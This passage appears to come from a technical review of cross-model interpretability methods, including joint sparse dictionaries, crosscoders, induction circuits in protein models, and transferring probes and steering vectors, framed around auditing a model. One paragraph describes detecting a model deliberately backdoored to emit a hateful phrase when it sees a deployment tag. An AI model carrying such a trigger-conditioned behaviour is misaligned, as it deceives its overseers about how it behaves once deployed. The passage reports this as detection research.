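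The researchers left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the one left out. Reconstruction quality for the attached model averaged 97.9% of what its own dedicated dictionary achieved, and each attachment took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method also worked for Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer made none of the original four models, and for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three-quarters of the layers use a different kind of attention.

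For Gemma, training both an encoder and a decoder gave 98% of the quality of a dedicated dictionary. Training only a new decoder, as in the reference feature atlas, gave 80%, and a linear map into an existing model's activation space, the approach of Atlas-Alignment, gave 69%. *SharedSAE* ran its own versions of the last two methods on its own dictionary, so the comparison may not reflect how well the original methods perform.

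### Is the agreement a product of the training?

Cross-reconstruction penalises latents that respond differently in different models, and shared selection activates each latent in all the models at once. A joint dictionary could therefore make models with little in common appear to share many features.

The objection is largely correct for crosscoders. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained a crosscoder on vision models and scored how well its latents matched across them. The score was 0.79 when the crosscoder combined its encoders as usual and zero when each encoder ran alone, so the agreement came entirely from giving every model the same code. The Universal SAE, whose encoders always run alone, scored 0.44.

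*SharedSAE* trained SPARC on four language models and found a similar problem. SPARC's median correlation fell from 0.94 to zero once each model selected its own latents. A median of zero overstates the failure, because rarely used latents dominated the median and about 7,600 latents still agreed well. SharedSAE's correlation fell only from 0.90 to 0.79.

Yet SharedSAE's training includes steps in which one model selects the latents alone, so its good result on this test is partly something it was optimised for. Its researchers ran several other checks:

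- They switched off the cross-reconstruction loss. In an earlier version of the experiment, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so the loss was responsible for some of the agreement but not most of it. Shared selection remained on.
- They ran the finished dictionary on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train it. The correlation was 0.72, so the latents had not merely adapted to the training passages.
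- They compared the directions of the latents in different models, which the selection step doesn't directly control. Similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. This is evidence of real sharing, but much weaker than the correlations between activations.
- They created three artificial models from the same 512 known concepts. The joint dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate dictionaries did, and recovery collapsed in a control where the models shared nothing.

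The paper presents attaching new models as the test that escapes the objection, because the frozen dictionary could not adapt to them, but the new encoder was still trained to fit the dictionary. For each latent, the encoder works much like a linear probe, so attaching a model amounts to fitting 32,768 probes at once. Good results show that the model's activations contain the information needed to tell when each latent should fire. They don't show that a dictionary trained on that model alone would contain the latent, or that the model's later layers use it. Attaching an untrained network would help separate these possibilities, since any latent that worked there, perhaps one that fires on a single word, would reveal little about what a trained model had learned.

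Dhimoila and colleagues also found that good cross-reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents match across models. A dictionary trained for cross-reconstruction scored 0.73 for translating activations between vision models but only 0.22 for matching individual latents. One trained to give the models similar codes scored 0.14 for translation and 0.60 for matching.

Together, the controls make it unlikely that SharedSAE's agreement is mostly an artefact. The four models evidently hold much of the same linearly readable information about the text. It is less certain how much of that information each model represents as separate features, and the correlation of 0.79 shouldn't be read as a measure of this.

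### Latents that belong to one model

A crosscoder appears to offer a simple way to detect features that have no counterpart in another model, as premise 4 requires. Its decoder directions can have any length. If a latent's direction has zero length in one model, the latent contributes nothing there and seems to belong to the other model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with a large group shared by both models and a group of four to five thousand specific to each. But most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning, and later work found two faults in the method.

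One problem arises when a dictionary has too few latents. A latent that serves both models reduces the error in both, so training favors it over one that serves a single model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, apparently because each had to cover several unrelated things to reduce the error enough to be learned. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 700 features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

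To fix this, they reserved some latents for shared features and penalised those less. They tested the change on a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever it saw a deployment tag, and about 90% of the latents specific to that model related to the planted behaviour. The researchers knew what they were looking for, but the test shows that a joint dictionary can isolate a real difference.

The second fault creates false differences between models. A crosscoder's sparsity penalty for a latent is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its directions in the two models. If both models contain a feature at strength 1, one shared latent with directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 and reconstruct the activations equally well. Since the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, the crosscoder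 can report one common feature as two exclusive ones. The penalty can also shrink a model's direction to zero when the feature is present but weak in that model.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 3,176 latents that a crosscoder had assigned only to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, to see whether each latent's direction also helped to explain the base model's activations. By their criteria, most of the latents were not specific to the chat model. A crosscoder that limited the number of active latents, instead of penalising their size, largely avoided this problem, because representing a shared concept with two exclusive latents would use two of the allowed active latents instead of one.

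SharedSAE fixes the length of every direction at one, so length can't show whether a latent belongs to a single model. It instead counts how often each model selects each latent. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents appeared to belong to a single model, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000 tokens. SharedSAE then examines the encoders' outputs, before any selection, for the 66 latents that looked most exclusive on the larger sample. Only 24 of these, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model alone, and 21 of the 24 responded only in Gemma.

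The four models may have more features of their own than the dictionary shows. The cross-reconstruction loss discourages model-specific latents, because a latent specific to Gemma, for example, can't help to reconstruct Llama's activations. Such features may be in the roughly 20% of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. An auditor who attached a science-only model to a frozen dictionary would face a worse version of this problem, because the dictionary has no latent for anything that only the new model has learned. Those features could appear only in the residual or as a mixture of latents with misleading labels.

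Two newer designs reserve part of the dictionary for features that the models don't share. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared language models with different architectures using a crosscoder that has latents dedicated to each model. Without choosing in advance what to look for, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in GPT-OSS-20B.

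Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, went further towards a common dictionary. They used fixed random projections to map the activations of ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 into a space of the same width. All three models then used one encoder and one shared decoder, so each shared latent had a single direction for all of them. Each model also had a private decoder. A learned gate, gᵢ, between 0 and 1, set the fraction of latent i sent to the shared decoder, and the remaining 1 − gᵢ went to the private one.

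The full system explained about 60% of the variance, and the shared part alone explained 54%, compared with 71% for separate dictionaries. Zhu and Luo then attached CLIP, which they had not used in training, by fitting a linear input layer and a new private decoder. The shared part explained 48–50% of CLIP's variance, and the full system explained 83%. So about a third of the variance needed the private decoder, much more than for the original models. An auditor could use that gap as a warning that the shared labels missed a good deal. But the division depends on how strongly training pushes each gate towards 0 or 1, and Zhu and Luo have no principled way of choosing that setting. They have tested the method only on vision models.

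### From the same text to different kinds of data

The researchers trained and tested SharedSAE's dictionary on English text, giving the same passages to all four original models. A few latents also responded to text in other languages, including one for positive appraisal that responded to French. But the paper leaves other languages largely untested, and even token alignment sometimes failed on scripts such as Khmer and Lao.

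The alignment method could in principle handle protein sequences by matching windows at the end of each of the language model's longer tokens. But a language model may treat a sequence as little more than a string of letters, so its latents for zinc or enzymes would be unlikely to fire in the right places.

Pairing different kinds of data is closer to what the proposal needs. SPARC linked image and text encoders through captioned photographs, but one of the models it used, CLIP, had already learned from such pairs. Dhimoila and colleagues ran a better test by joining DINOv2, which had learned only from images, to a text-only version of RoBERTa. They translated activations between the two models and could then classify ImageNet photographs from the category names about as accurately as an earlier method that connected the models with an ordinary neural network. A model that has never seen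 text can therefore be usefully connected to words. However, the experiment covered familiar categories of object and did not test whether each latent had the right name.

In experiments with vision models, Dhimoila and colleagues found that aligning dictionaries also required some paired inputs. When they matched only the overall distributions of activations, with no information about which inputs corresponded, individual latents matched no better than without any alignment, with a score of zero. Pairing 0.1% of the data raised the score to 0.54, and pairing 1% raised it to 0.80.

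That is encouraging for fields with some annotation, but less so for fields with none. In a collection of a million proteins, 1% would be 10,000 proteins with written descriptions. The pairs would also be coarser than those in SharedSAE, because each description applies to a whole protein. Simon and Zou's signal 939 fires at one amino acid, so the pairing wouldn't identify which part of the sequence corresponds to which words.

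A search for dictionaries trained jointly on several protein models found only dictionaries for single models, such as Simon and Zou's. The search did not cover models of genomes, molecules or physical systems, or scientific models paired with language models, so joint dictionaries may exist for those. Two protein models that use one token per amino acid would be a natural first pair for a joint dictionary, since their tokens already line up.

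## Circuits that recur in models of proteins, genomes and other non-text data

Latents are hard to match between two models that can't take the same inputs. Circuits are easier to compare because a researcher can build the same task from words for one model and amino acids for the other, then check whether both solve it the same way. The best-understood circuit in language models copies repeated patterns, and many proteins contain repeats.

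### Induction heads

Suppose a language model has read the sequence A B C A B and has to predict what comes next. An induction circuit arrives at C in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The position that holds C now also carries the information "preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final B looks for a position marked "preceded by B". It finds C and copies it to the output, which makes C the likely next token.

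Neither step depends on what A, B and C mean. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing an induction circuit by hand into a small language model whose other weights were random. They copied no weights from a trained model and used only a few statistics of a trained model's behavior on random tokens. After training on 30 million words, the model predicted text as well as one that started from a network already trained on English (a perplexity of 70.5 against 70.9, where lower is better). A model that started from entirely random weights reached 88.4.

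To find induction heads, researchers usually give a model a string of random tokens twice. For each token in the repeat, they measure how strongly a head attends to whatever followed that token the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.87 to 0.98 in all eight small language models it examined, compared with about 0.01 for chance. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models.

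Induction heads recur, but not in fixed positions. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same starting network three times, varying the vocabulary and the order of the data, and no induction head appeared in the same position in all three runs. The number of heads also depends on the architecture. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models. A model trained only on scientific data may therefore form few induction heads if it has another way to copy.

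### Locating a circuit in a protein model

Evolution often duplicates a stretch of a protein, and mutations then make the two copies diverge. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (Kantroo, 2025) reports that protein language models assign unusually high likelihoods to sequences with repeated motifs. The effect was strongest in transformers, the architecture in which researchers first found induction heads.

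In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that two protein models, ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million), use to complete repeated segments. They hid one amino acid in one copy of a segment, so that the model could predict it from the other copy. Some repeats were random strings, some were identical repeats from real proteins, and some were real repeats whose copies differed in up to half of their amino acids. In these approximate repeats, the hidden amino acid was the same in both copies but always next to a mutation.

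| Type of repeat | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Identical, natural | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate, natural | 79.0% | 79.7% |

To locate the circuit, the researchers compared each sequence with an altered version that no longer contained the repeat. In one example, the hidden letter in LSFYG_PFALG is V, which the model can find in the other copy, LSFYGVAFALG. The altered version replaces that second copy with IAYFAISYSIA, in which every amino acid has given way to the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it. The procedure was then as follows:

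1. Run the model on both versions and record the activations of every attention head and MLP.
2. For each component, estimate how much the log probability of V would change if the component's activation on the original were swapped for its activation on the altered version. Pomerants and colleagues used a gradient-based approximation, which is much faster than making every swap.
3. Keep the components with the largest effects as the candidate circuit. Give all the others their activations from the altered version, and measure how well the model still predicts V.

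The score for the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (L_circuit − L_altered) / (L_original − L_altered)

The three L values are the average log probabilities of the correct amino acid with only the circuit intact, on the altered input, and on the original input. If these were −0.5, −3.2 and −0.2, F would be 2.7/3.0, or 0.9.

Pomerants and colleagues accepted a circuit once its faithfulness exceeded 85%. In ESM-3, the circuits contained about 14% of the components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. In ESM-C, they contained about 25% for every type. The circuit for approximate repeats also handled exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully handle approximate ones. Which components belong to a circuit depends somewhat on how the input is altered. Other ways of destroying the repeat gave larger circuits, though with a shared core.

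### How ESM-3 and ESM-C complete a repeat

The researchers repeated the search on different samples and kept only the attention heads that it selected consistently. They then clustered these heads by what they attended to, and each model's heads formed three groups:

| Heads attend to | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Positions at a fixed distance before or after | 99 | 62 |
| Particular amino acids | 43 | 28 |
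| The matching position in the other copy (induction heads) | 7 | 12 |

The grouping is slightly less certain for ESM-C. One statistical criterion favoured two groups, but the researchers chose three because that grouping was easier to interpret.

Keeping about 3% of the MLP neurons per layer in ESM-3, or 7% in ESM-C, preserved most of the circuit's performance. Many of these neurons responded to one amino acid or to a set of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. Others were more active inside repeats.

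The components complete a repeat in three phases. In the early layers, the fixed-distance heads and the neurons for amino acids build up a description of each position's surroundings, which lets the model line up the two copies. In the middle layers, the induction heads attend from the hidden position to its counterpart and copy the amino acid found there. They are the first heads or neurons to push the prediction towards the right answer, while the neurons that respond to repeats often push against it. In the final layers, the MLPs adjust the probabilities, with a small contribution from the heads that favour particular amino acids.

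The main difference between the models concerns secondary structure, the local shapes such as helices into which a protein folds. ESM-3's circuit includes neurons that respond to glycine and proline, which tend to disrupt helices, and ESM-C's has none. Pomerants and colleagues suggest this is because ESM-3 was also trained on protein structures and functional annotations, while ESM-C was trained only on sequences. But the models also differ in size, and comparing only these two can't separate the explanations. ESM-C is the better example of a model trained only on scientific data, because functional annotations reflect categories that biologists devised.

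The mechanism fails when the evidence for a repeat is weak. ESM-3's accuracy was 45% on repeats of up to ten amino acids in which more than a quarter had mutated, compared with 96% on equally mutated repeats longer than 25. In a separate test, the researchers gradually mutated one copy of an identical repeat. The induction heads' contribution held steady and then dropped sharply, at 30–40% mutated for repeats of length 10 and around 70% for length 20. Both models also had low accuracy (43% and 48%) when one copy had gained or lost amino acids. These changes shift the distance between matching positions partway through the repeat, so heads that rely on fixed distances may fail.

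This is good evidence that a model can form induction heads without learning from prose. The heads also cause the correct prediction, so the resemblance extends beyond attention patterns. But the study covered only two models from the same family and one task, and completing a repeat is much like the copying that induction heads do in text. The researchers analysed only cases the models got right and defined the list of concepts for the neurons by hand.

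### Learning from examples without human text

In-context learning is more demanding than copying because the model must infer a rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case, without any change to its weights. Researchers have studied this ability mainly in language models, and some attribute it to particular properties of human language.

Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested that explanation on Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. They wrote 100 functions that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. The models saw a series of example inputs and outputs, then had to produce the output for a new input. For Evo2, the researchers replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen nucleotides and separated the examples with a third.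 For the language model Qwen3, they used randomly chosen digits instead of nucleotides.

Accuracy in both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. After 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model about 35%. Always guessing the most common output did worse than either and did not improve with more examples.

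The largest Evo2 model copied the input correctly in 62.5% of trials, against 12.5% for the largest Qwen3 model. It also flipped every bit correctly in 62.5% of trials, which Qwen3 never did. But Qwen3 was better at some functions that depend on counting the ones and zeros. The result for each function comes from only eight trials, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Qwen3 also copies easily when the examples have a more familiar layout, so the test doesn't establish which model is better at in-context learning in general.

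Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the test to other kinds of data in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, using 128 trials per function. They added a control that shuffles the outputs among the examples. A model that relies only on how common each output is would do equally well with the shuffled examples, so any drop in accuracy measures how much the model learned from the correct pairing.

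| Data | Model | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Qwen3-14B | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Genomes | Evo2-40B | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Proteins | ProGen2-base | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| Integer sequences | NextTerm-440M | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Time series | TimesFM 2.5 | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Images | ImageGPT-large | 43.5% | 18.3% |

Correct pairing helped in all six, but it made no difference to a model trained on chess games and raised the accuracy of a model trained on piano music by only about one percentage point. These negative results are weak because both models had only about 50 million parameters, and a different way of encoding the bits as chess moves or notes might have worked better.

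The researchers then tested whether the same functions benefited most in each kind of data, by calculating the rank correlation between every two kinds in their gains from correct pairing across all 100 functions. Images had a correlation of 0.44 with language but at most 0.15 with the rest. Among the five kinds other than images, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.89. The highest was between genomes and proteins, which the researchers connect to the biological relationship between DNA and amino acids. But the prompts were bit strings spelled in randomly chosen letters, so it is unclear how that relationship would explain the correlation.

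### When similar behaviour has different causes

Two models' strengths can be correlated without a shared mechanism, because some functions are easier for almost any learner. A function that depends on one input bit leaves fewer possibilities to rule out than one that depends on all eight. In the 2025 experiment, both Evo2 and Qwen3 became less accurate as the number of relevant bits rose. Breslow, Han and colleagues therefore say that the models converge on which tasks are difficult for them, and distinguish this from convergence in internal geometry.

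Even for language models, researchers have proposed more than one mechanism for in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Evo2 could use either or neither, since many of its layers use convolutions instead of attention. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues left the comparison of circuits to future work. The evidence on forecasting is also limited to behaviour. *Context parroting* (2025) describes how time-series models often predict by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the latest one and repeating what came next, which looks like what induction heads do.

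Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows that even text models that behave alike can use very different mechanisms. In one task, the model must continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three models, each with about a billion active parameters, preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts. Xu sorted their attention heads by what they attended to and disabled one group at a time. In Pythia, disabling the previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points. In OLMo, disabling them raised accuracy by 6 points, while disabling heads that attend to the repeated name seriously reduced it. In OLMoE, disabling heads that attend to the name the model should produce seriously reduced accuracy.

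Xu covered four tasks, and in the twelve combinations of task and model, no two depended mainly on the same type of head to a similar degree. There was only one training run of each model, so some of these differences might also appear between two runs of the same model. In Pythia, disabling heads that attend to the correct name, as their label suggests, made the model 7 points more accurate, a result that should especially concern an auditor.

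Similar weights are not conclusive evidence of a shared mechanism either. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, searched 22 text and genomic models for rows of weights that produce unusually large activations. Such rows recurred in both kinds of model, and deleting them usually did more harm than deleting other rows in the same layer. But the effect of deletion ranged from a slight decrease in the model's loss to an increase of almost 700%, and the rows worked in different ways in the two genomic models that the researchers studied closely.

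### Modular addition: one algorithm, several circuits

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks learn it well, and researchers can work out in detail how they compute it, so it is a useful test of what "the same mechanism" means.

Trained networks place the numbers around a circle, a pattern that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as robust across studies. For a clock with n hours, the number a sits at the angle θₐ = 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number called the frequency. A network generally has several such circles with different frequencies, and the frequencies vary between training runs.

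In 2023, Zhong and co-authors described two circuits for combining the numbers a and b. The "clock" circuit adds their angles. The "pizza" circuit adds their positions as vectors, which gives

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b) = 2 cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) · (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

The resulting vector lies along a line halfway between the two angles, which is enough to determine their sum. Its length depends on how far apart the angles are. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the vector has length zero and the network must use its other circles. Networks trained on the same data thus seemed to learn different algorithms, which made modular addition a counterexample to universality.

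McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both circuits carry out one abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one circle, which narrows the answer down to a set of candidates. The output layer then combines the evidence from all the circles. In an idealised version, the score for a candidate answer k is

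score(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

with one term for each frequency. Every term equals 1 for the right answer. Suppose n is 59 and the network uses frequencies 3 and 10, so that the right answer scores 2. A candidate that is wrong by 20 gets 0.99 from frequency 3, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.77 from frequency 10, for a total of 0.22.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. They prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate right from wrong answers grows only logarithmically with n, and trained networks followed this prediction.

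This description of the shared algorithm is specific enough to test, whereas a loose enough one would fit any two networks that give the same answers. When McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the waves the theory predicts, networks with one to four layers kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

The clock and pizza circuits are more alike than they first seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found that those thought to learn clocks added vectors in their first layer, as the pizza networks did. The exception was a design that feeds the two numbers in separately instead of adding or mixing them first. Its first layer arranged the pairs of numbers on a torus, the surface of a ring, while the others arranged them on a disc. The disc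 is a flattened version of the torus, and the researchers argue that every design completes the computation in the same way.

Even so, an auditor who compared these networks latent by latent could easily conclude that they had learned different things, because a latent for frequency 3 has no match in a network that uses frequencies 7 and 22. The two networks use the same algorithm, and Barez and colleagues call this weak universality. A label for the algorithm applies to the whole network.

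### Names for operations

Circuits avoid one of the obstacles to copying labels. The test for induction heads uses random tokens from any vocabulary, so an auditor doesn't need sentences that a protein model can read. In ESM-3's repeat circuit, 106 of the 149 heads are either induction heads or heads that attend to a fixed distance. In ESM-C's, 74 of the 102 are. Both kinds are familiar from language models, so the auditor could name over 70% of the heads in each circuit without knowing any biology. That share would probably be lower for a task less like copying text.

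Pomerants and colleagues recognised the attention heads and neurons that respond to particular amino acids because they had the alphabet of proteins and biologists' tables of which amino acids replace one another. A language model's circuits would not have supplied names for these heads and neurons.

The name of an operation also doesn't specify what it acts on. "Induction head" is a correct label for a head in ESM-3 whether the repeat it completes binds a metal or holds the protein in shape. In a model like STEM AI, the same label would fit a head that copies chemical symbols and one that copies information about a person. Language models also have what *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a word instead of its exact tokens. An auditor who found one in a science-only model would still have to name the concepts it copied.

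Knowing the operation can help the auditor find those names. Once the auditor has disabled a head and confirmed that it does the copying, the directions it reads from and writes to are a good place to look for the copied content.

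## Moving probes, steering vectors and dictionaries between models

An auditor who has found an important direction in one model can try moving it into another. If the two models share the feature, a probe should still separate inputs with the property it detects from inputs without it, and a steering vector should still change the outputs in the same way. This is a stricter test than matching latents by when they fire, because the direction has to work on examples that weren't used for the matching.

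### Two rules for moving a direction

Because a direction in one model's activation space doesn't exist in another's, researchers start by fitting a linear map between the models. They run the same texts through models A and B, record the activation vectors h_A and h_B for each text, and choose the matrix M and offset b that minimise

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum is the error in predicting B's activations from A's. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the entries of M small so that the map doesn't fit noise. The texts don't need to be labeled.

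A steering vector δ is a change in activations. Adding δ to model A's activations h_A changes the predicted activations of model B from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mδ + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for B is Mδ.

A probe w gives activations h_A the score w·h_A, and its counterpart w′ should give the corresponding activations in B the same score. If we ignore the offset, which shifts every score by the same amount, w′·(M h_A) must equal w·h_A for every input. If M is invertible, w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw.

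The two rules can give very different results. Suppose each model has two activations, and the map from A to B doubles the first and halves the second. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and the cosine similarity between the two results is only 0.47. An input with activations (3, 1) in A gets a probe score of 4. Its activations in B are (6, 0.5), and the new probe gives 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 0.5, which is also 4. If an auditor moved the probe by the steering rule instead, the score would be 12.25, with 12 coming from the first activation.

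If the map is a rotation, the two rules give the same vector. If the models have different widths, M has no inverse, so researchers fit a second map N from B back to A. Since w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B, the probe for B is Nᵀw.

### Testing the rules on three families of models

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, then moved directions for two concepts: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

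The best probe for a concept was not its best steering vector, even within one model. A common steering vector is the mean difference Δμ, the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. Sadeghi and Becker compared it with a family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. A small λ gives less weight to directions in which those examples vary a lot, and a very large λ leaves the mean difference almost unchanged. The best probes scored 0.96–0.98 at separating the two groups (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, directions near the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference when both disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. In Gemma the mean difference was almost useless as a probe for truthfulness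 but still steered the model.

When they moved each kind of direction by its own rule, probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance score of the target model's own probe. Steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 combinations of models and concept. Using the wrong rule often destroyed the effect:

| Directions moved | Share kept, own rule | Share kept, other rule |
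|---|---|---|
| Probes into Gemma | 0.86 to 0.91 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| Probes into Llama or Qwen | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Steering vectors out of Gemma | 0.62 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Steering vectors out of Llama or Qwen | 0.44 to 0.93 | 0.21 to 0.85 |

The advantage of probes over steering vectors is less certain than the need for two rules. Probe scores flatten out near 1, which hides losses. On a scale that measures the separation between the groups more directly, probes kept 65–79% of their original score and did better than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 combinations. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, nine combinations were inconclusive. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in B's activations on new neutral texts but only 13–47% on the texts about the concepts, so the maps may have caused some of the loss in steering.

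### A direction can work without matching

A successful transfer shows that a direction works in the target model, but not that both models represent the concept identically. When Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the transferred vectors had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet steered Gemma about 70% as strongly.

A transferred steering vector can work even when it points in a very different direction from the model's own. Suppose only the first of a model's two activations affects its output, the model's own steering vector is (1, 3), and the transferred one is (1, −1). Both vectors work because both increase the first activation, but their cosine similarity is −0.45. Something similar probably happened in Gemma, because most of the length of its own sentiment vector lay along directions that carry little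 information about sentiment.

Transferring a probe has a limitation similar to that of attaching a new model to SharedSAE. The information the probe needs might be spread across several of B's features, with no single feature for the concept. An auditor could then use the probe to detect the concept in B but would be wrong to label one of B's latents with it.

### Stitching small models to large ones

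Another way to test a map is to stitch two models together by running the early layers of one, mapping its activations into the other, and finishing the computation there. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this with a small and a large model from each of three families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when one failed to undo the other. The table gives the loss on web text, where lower is better.

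| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The hybrid that started in GPT-2 small and finished in GPT-2 medium predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small. Every other hybrid did clearly worse than both of the models it combined. Still, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the later layers could use most of what they received through the map. Chen and colleagues take this as support for a weak form of universality. The test was a favourable one because the models in each pair share a tokenizer and learned from the same data.

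Moving a whole dictionary requires both rules. Each row of the encoder detects a latent, as a probe does, and each column of the decoder writes a latent's direction, as a steering vector does. With M mapping from the small model to the large one and N mapping back, the dictionary for the large model is

W_enc′ = W_enc N

W_dec′ = M W_dec

with matching changes to the offsets. This is equivalent to mapping the large model's activations down, applying the original dictionary, and mapping the result back up.

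The moved dictionaries reconstructed the large models' activations poorly. Unexplained variance rose from 17% in the small model to 52% in the large one for Pythia, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2, and from 21% to 42% for Gemma. One cause is the difference in width. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per position and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a dictionary moved from the smaller model can read from at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger one. It can't detect features that lie entirely in the other 1,280 dimensions, which could include features that only the larger model has.

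Further training mostly fixed the moved dictionary's reconstruction. Starting from that dictionary, Chen and colleagues reached about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M with 30–50% less computation than starting from random directions. The latents stayed closer to their starting directions than randomly initialised ones did, but they still moved, so an auditor would need to recheck each inherited label after training.

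### Which directions survive the move

Chen and colleagues also moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and tested them on eight classification tasks. Without retraining, probes that used a few latents from the moved dictionary beat randomly chosen latents on average. They were poor at identifying programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same latents fixed this. The latents evidently still carried the information, but in different proportions.

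Their steering vectors switched Gemma's replies from English to another language. The 9B model replied in German 83% of the time with a vector transferred from the 2B model, and 85% of the time with its own. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. An auditor who relied on the transferred vector might wrongly conclude that the 9B model had no direction for Greek. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

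Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text, which was also the data used to fit the maps. Fitting does little to make a map accurate for directions that rarely appear in the data. This is a problem for audits, where the rare concepts may be the most important ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the fitting data didn't include the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

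The comparison with the target's own vector can also mislead when that vector is weak. For French, the moved vector worked 69% of the time and the 9B model's own vector only 9%. Both vectors came from the same standard method, which can therefore miss a direction that exists in the model.

To find out which kinds of latent transfer best, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version and semantic if it fired on only some. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly. An average score for the whole dictionary would therefore be a poor guide to how well any one semantic latent transfers, and those are the latents an auditor most wants to name.

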